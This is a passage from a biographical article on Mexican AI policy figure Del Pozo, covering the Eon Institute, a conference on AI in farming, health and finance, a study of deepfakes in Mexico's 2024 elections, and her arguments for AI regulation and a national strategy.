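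INAI's abolition does not affect the trial's findings, and any ministry can still read the report. But INAI's staff had followed the project and had the authority to turn its advice into guidance for companies. They had more than a year to do so between the report's publication and the Senate's vote to abolish INAI. The federal declaration on AI ethics of January 2026 has similar aims, but nothing links it to the ten companies' work.

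## The Eon Institute, advisory work and public positions

The tests with organisations in Uruguay ended in April 2023. That summer the Eon Resilience Lab left C Minds and became the Eon Institute, a separate think tank led by Del Pozo. Most of her earlier work had appeared under the name of C Minds or a larger partner, so her own opinions are easier to identify after 2023.

### A spin-out from C Minds

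A spin-out is a new organisation formed from part of an existing one, usually by staff who leave together and take their projects and contacts with them. A company often keeps shares in a business it spins out, but a think tank normally has no shares to keep, so any continuing link is through people and contracts. The Eon Institute's link to C Minds is Del Pozo, who also works as a senior consultant for C Minds, according to her Wilson Center profile. The profile calls the institute "independent" and does not describe the consultancy. Consultants are usually paid, so she probably still earned part of her income from her former employer.

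The reason for the split is not public. By 2023 the lab had its own name, director and foreign partners. A plausible motive, though only a guess, is that a separate organisation can apply for grants without going through a parent that also works on conservation and city government. The institute's stated mission, to "future-proof society" as technology changes quickly, is almost the same as the title of the lab's old web page, so the aim seems not to have changed.

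Daniela Rojas Arroyo is the only colleague who appears regularly beside Del Pozo. She was a project coordinator in September 2023, when WIRED en Español listed her on a summit panel about inclusive AI, and a senior programme officer by November 2024. *Daniela Rojas Arroyo*, an undated Wilson Center profile, calls her a project manager. The institute looks small, though it may have had other staff. It does not seem to have published accounts or a list of funders. Its best-documented partners are the Wilson Center in Washington and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a liberal German political foundation.

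Del Pozo's title varies between sources. WIRED's programme listed her as chief executive in 2023, and the Inter-American Dialogue has used both "CEO" and, in its profile of her, "founder and director". The institute's own publication uses "Founder and Director". The difference probably means little, since a Spanish-speaking organisation may call its head a *directora*, which English writers can translate as either "director" or "chief executive".

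### The conference on farming, health and finance

The Wilson Center and the institute held a conference in Mexico City on what AI could do for three parts of the economy. The undated conference programme appears in the Wilson Center's *AI Governance in Latin America*. Del Pozo gave opening remarks with Kellee Wicker, who directed the Wilson Center's technology programme, and then moderated the panel on finance.

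Rojas Arroyo moderated the agriculture panel, whose speakers came from the berry company Driscoll's, Agronorman Agricultura Cognitiva and Grupo Trimex. Miriam Bello of FTI Consulting moderated the health care panel, with speakers from PROSPERia, AppLifepluslatam and an association of health technology firms. Gustavo Salaiz of Fintech Mexico, Itzul Girón of Celestial Dynamics and Jorge Ortiz of Tantan were on Del Pozo's panel.

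All nine panellists came from companies or industry associations. They could describe what stops a business from adopting AI better than most officials could. But the event was billed as a discussion of governance, and no panel included a regulator, patient group, farm workers' union or bank customer. People in those positions might have raised different problems, such as a wrongly refused loan.

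The main written result is *Mexico's Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the Wilson Center's Latin America blog, which credits it to both Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo. The post gives Mexico's 2023 place in a readiness index as last year's, so it dates from 2024. It describes Claudia Sheinbaum as a former mayor of Mexico City rather than president-elect, which suggests that it appeared before the 2 June election.

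The post describes different obstacles in each sector:

- In agriculture, there is little information about what farms need, few workers have training, digital infrastructure is inadequate and government support is weak.
- Health institutions worry about privacy and bias. Even those that are keen on AI hesitate to proceed without clear guidance on regulation.
- Financial firms were expected to move faster than the others but have disappointed, and some analysts warn of an "AI bubble" in which hopes for productivity run far ahead of adoption.

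The health example is the most useful for Del Pozo's wider argument. A clear rule, even a fairly strict one, could speed up the adoption of a technology, although people often assume that regulation slows it. Suppose a hospital wants software that flags early signs of eye disease in scans. If its lawyers cannot tell whether it may send the scans to an outside company, or who is liable for a missed diagnosis, the safest decision is to go without the software. The post explains how this problem arises but does not estimate how many hospitals face it.

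The post also calls progress in Mexico slow and cites a forecast by the consultancy KPMG that more than half of Mexican companies would use AI within three years. This is further evidence that the adoption figures Del Pozo showed in 2019 did not describe Mexican firms in general.

### A study of AI in the 2024 elections

The institute's most substantial known publication is the policy paper *Generative AI and Its Influence on Mexico's 2024 Elections* (Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo, 2024), which examined whether people had used generative AI to mislead voters. The Naumann Foundation, which commissioned similar work in India and South Africa, published the paper in November. The German Council on Foreign Relations followed with a notice of the same title on 4 December (DGAP, 2024).

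To supply the data, the council's researchers searched news coverage from January to July 2024 with a media monitoring tool and collected 5,934 items. After they removed duplicates and stories unrelated to the Mexican election, 44 cases remained. The institute then discussed AI's role in the campaign with 13 experts, in a round table and individual interviews. The experts included academics, fact-checkers, an official of the Organization of American States and a public policy manager at Meta.

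Of the 44 cases, 22 imitated a politician's voice or image. Typically, a fake recording had a candidate praise an opponent or threaten to end social programmes. Many of the supposed deepfakes were in fact "shallowfakes", made with ordinary editing software, so even 44 may overstate how much generative AI was used. None of the cases targeted election infrastructure. The two authors concluded that malicious use was "surprisingly minimal" and found no clear evidence that it had changed any result.

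They gave three reasons. Sheinbaum was so far ahead that neither side had much to gain from an aggressive AI campaign, and she won 59.4% to 27.92%. Unequal internet access limited what a purely digital campaign could achieve. Campaign teams also lacked the money and skills to use the tools well.

The first reason is convincing for the presidential race but explains less about the rest of the election. Voters were also filling more than 20,000 local posts, and some of those contests must have been close. Several of the fakes in the paper come from local races, including Acapulco, Los Cabos and Tuxtepec. The paper does not compare close and one-sided contests, which would have tested the explanation. News monitoring also misses any fake that no journalist has noticed. The paper cites a survey in which 28% of Mexicans used WhatsApp for news, and a false recording could spread widely through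 private messages there without appearing in any article.

In at least two cases, politicians blamed AI for material that experts judged to be genuine. This tactic, known as the "liar's dividend", relies on voters knowing that convincing fakes exist, which makes a real recording easier to deny. The evidence that the material was genuine is not very firm. In one case it was a detection tool's rating of 95% authenticity, and the paper warns elsewhere that such tools are unreliable for audio.

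Criminals used politicians' faces to sell false investments, and at least two cases involved fake intimate images of women candidates. *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (2025), a study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, treats this abuse as especially worrying. It compares Mexico with Brazil and describes the presence of AI in their 2024 elections as uneven but expanding. That description is reasonably consistent with the Mexican paper. A few fake intimate images can seriously harm the women depicted and discourage others from standing, though they will hardly affect a national vote.

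Del Pozo and Rojas Arroyo made nine groups of recommendations. These included visible labels on AI-generated political content, transparency reports from social media platforms with regular outside audits, new penalties for electoral manipulation, and a permanent task force drawn from government, companies and civil society. They also proposed training for electoral officials and public education. Meta had sponsored both of Del Pozo's earlier trials of draft rules, and one of its managers was among the 13 experts. Mandatory reports and audits would create work for Meta, so on this subject at least the institute did not simply repeat the company's preferences.

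Labelling would be hard to enforce because people who make fraudulent recordings will not label them. Platforms would have to recognise the fakes themselves, and the paper acknowledges that current detection tools often fail. It also proposes AI systems to monitor political forums for gender-based abuse and alert moderators or the police. These could help candidates under attack, but they would also give the authorities a way to monitor political speech. The paper calls for such systems to be "responsible and ethical" without saying who would control them.

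Existing law covered part of the problem. The electoral tribunal fined the National Action Party (PAN), an opposition party, over an AI-generated image of a child in an advertisement. The *Ley Olimpia*, a set of reforms against digital sexual violence, also applied to fake intimate images, but no court had used it in such a case by the time of the paper. For those images, Mexico needed enforcement more than another law. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI and it's influence in Mexico's 2024 elections*, a summary for general readers, similarly says that institutions lack effective ways to deal with the risks.

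### The UK council, Congress and public talks

Del Pozo's profiles also describe her as a member of the United Kingdom's Emerging Technologies Advisory Council in Mexico. The name suggests a group of local specialists who advise British diplomats on technology, but the profiles do not explain what the council does, who else belongs to it or when she joined. *UK Science & Innovation Network in Mexico*, a British government page, describes the embassy's work on AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms, but does not mention the council. Neither does the government's *UK Science and Innovation Network summary* (2024), which lists AI among the subjects on which the two countries have cooperated.

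The membership is still believable, because C Minds had worked on the 2018 AI study for the British government and British diplomats therefore had reason to know her. The embassy also shared her main policy aim. Energía Debate's *Propone embajada británica creación de una agencia de inteligencia artificial en México* reports on an embassy document that recommended a national AI strategy and a digital agency close to the president. The article names neither Del Pozo nor the council, and many people in Mexico wanted a strategy, so it would be a mistake to credit her with the document.

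The profiles are equally vague about her contact with Congress. According to them, her work has been "shared in" the Senate and the lower house. That could mean testimony to a committee or a talk at an event in the building, like the 2019 summit of think tanks that met at the Senate. Without a date or a committee, it is safer to assume the latter. The same sentence lists *Forbes*, *WIRED*, *Bloomberg Businessweek* and several Mexican outlets, again without titles or dates.

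The profiles also credit her with a TED Talk but do not name the event. It may have been a TEDx talk, which local organisers run under licence from TED, as speakers and event programmes often drop the "x". WIRED's biography, which probably dates from 2020 or 2021, already called her a TED speaker, so she probably gave the talk during her years at C Minds.

Her appearance on a podcast from Rice University in Houston is much better documented. She recorded the Baker Institute's *Mexico's Artificial Intelligence Future Pt. 1* (2025) with Alejandro Dabdoub on 6 February 2025, and it was released on 17 February. They discussed responsible AI, its effect on jobs, and the barriers facing Mexico after Sheinbaum created a federal agency for digital transformation. In their introduction, the hosts ask whether the government would commit enough money and find the right partners in universities and business,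 but these questions are not evidence of Del Pozo's own opinions.

### Her case for a strategy and for regulation

The fullest short statement of her views came after Microsoft announced on 24 September 2024 that it would invest $1.3 billion in cloud computing and AI infrastructure in Mexico over three years. The company also wanted to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. The Inter-American Dialogue's newsletter asked several specialists what Mexico would gain, and published their answers as *What Is the Future of Mexico's Tech Investments?*, by Mezura-Montes, González Fernández and colleagues. Del Pozo answered jointly with Ricardo Baeza-Yates, director of research at Northeastern University in Silicon Valley, and there is no way to tell who contributed which point.

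They expected Mexico to benefit because, by their account, it had the fifth-best AI infrastructure in the region. But they thought the social benefit would depend on whether the new government promoted education, training and responsible innovation. Data centres let a company run AI systems, but people still have to notice local problems, collect suitable data and build tools that work in local conditions. A country without such people will mostly buy products designed for other places.

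Erik Zamora, an AI researcher at the National Polytechnic Institute, agreed about skills but was more sceptical of Microsoft's plan to train five million people in three years. He noted that Mexican higher education produces only about six million graduates in that time, and he expected the training to be much shallower than a degree. That expectation fits the budget. Even if Microsoft spent the whole $1.3 billion on training, it would have $260 per person, and much of the money was for infrastructure. Zamora also thought that the hard part for businesses was finding the right tasks for AI, a problem that a national strategy would not solve.

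Nicolás Mariscal, chairman of the Mexican company Grupo Marhnos, put more emphasis on public funding, and wanted the state to spend more on science and work more closely with business. His complaint about underinvestment is well founded. Mexico spent 0.27% of GDP on research and development in 2022, according to the British government's summary. Del Pozo and Baeza-Yates did not propose a budget, a weakness in their answer because training and education policies need one.

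They were firmer about law, writing that Mexico needed tools to govern AI, "the first being a regulation of the use of AI", which would promote legitimate applications, transparency and accountability when something goes wrong. Del Pozo had not proposed regulation in her 2019 slides. The trial of transparency rules with Mexican companies came in between and may have influenced her, though she does not say so in the answer. By 2024 generative AI had also made calls for regulation much more common.

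A law on the *use* of AI would apply to a bank that uses it to refuse loans or a hospital that uses it to sort patients, but would leave the training of large models mostly unregulated. That is a sensible place for Mexico to begin, since foreign companies build most of the leading models, while Mexican regulators have authority over the bank and the hospital. Such a law would do less about harms that begin with the model itself, such as software that gives dangerous instructions to anyone who asks. Efrén Mezura-Montes of the University of Veracruz wanted a more demanding standard, with evaluations that guarantee that AI tools can do no harm. No test can guarantee that for a general-purpose system, so accountability after a failure is more practical, although it comes too late to protect the first victims.

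Del Pozo and Baeza-Yates wrote that Mexico was "in debt" compared with other Latin American countries because it lacked a national strategy. The same complaint had appeared in the blog post, which cited Mexico's fall in the readiness index. Karen González Fernández, a philosopher at the Universidad Panamericana, also wanted a broader government plan that would settle what part Mexico should play in AI globally. The call for a strategy was therefore close to a consensus among specialists, and Del Pozo's version differed mainly in putting regulation first.

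She and Baeza-Yates also pointed to environmental harm, giving the example of a data centre in Querétaro, a state with serious water shortages. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres remove it by evaporating water, which is cheap and saves electricity but takes that water out of the local supply. Evaporating one litre carries away roughly 0.68 kilowatt-hours of heat. A hypothetical 10-megawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would lose about 350,000 litres a day, about what 2,300 people use at 150 litres each. Closed systems that cool with air or recirculated liquid need far less water, but usually more electricity.

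The answer gives no figures for the Querétaro site and does not discuss its cooling system, so it does not show how large the risk is. González Fernández shared the concern and asked the government to consider natural resources when it oversaw the investment. The other three contributors did not mention water. A requirement to publish each site's water use would have been an obvious next step and would fit the transparency Del Pozo asks for elsewhere.

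Federal officials have since used some similar language. In July 2026 the head of Secihti, the science ministry, said that public infrastructure, training, access to knowledge and clear rules should guide the development of new technologies. These ideas were common by then, and nothing connects the speech to Del Pozo.

### Her current position

The podcast of February 2025 is the last firmly dated evidence that Del Pozo was running the Eon Institute. The institute's most recent known dated work is the election paper of November 2024. She may well still be its director in December 2026, but a small think tank can change its leadership or close in 22 months.

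The undated profiles cannot fill the gap. The A+ Alliance directory still lists her as director of the Eon Resilience Lab at C Minds, a post that ended in 2023, even though the same website advertises a call for applications for 2026. The Wilson Center and Inter-American Dialogue profiles could be equally out of date, and they are the only sources for her consultancy at C Minds and her seat on the British council.
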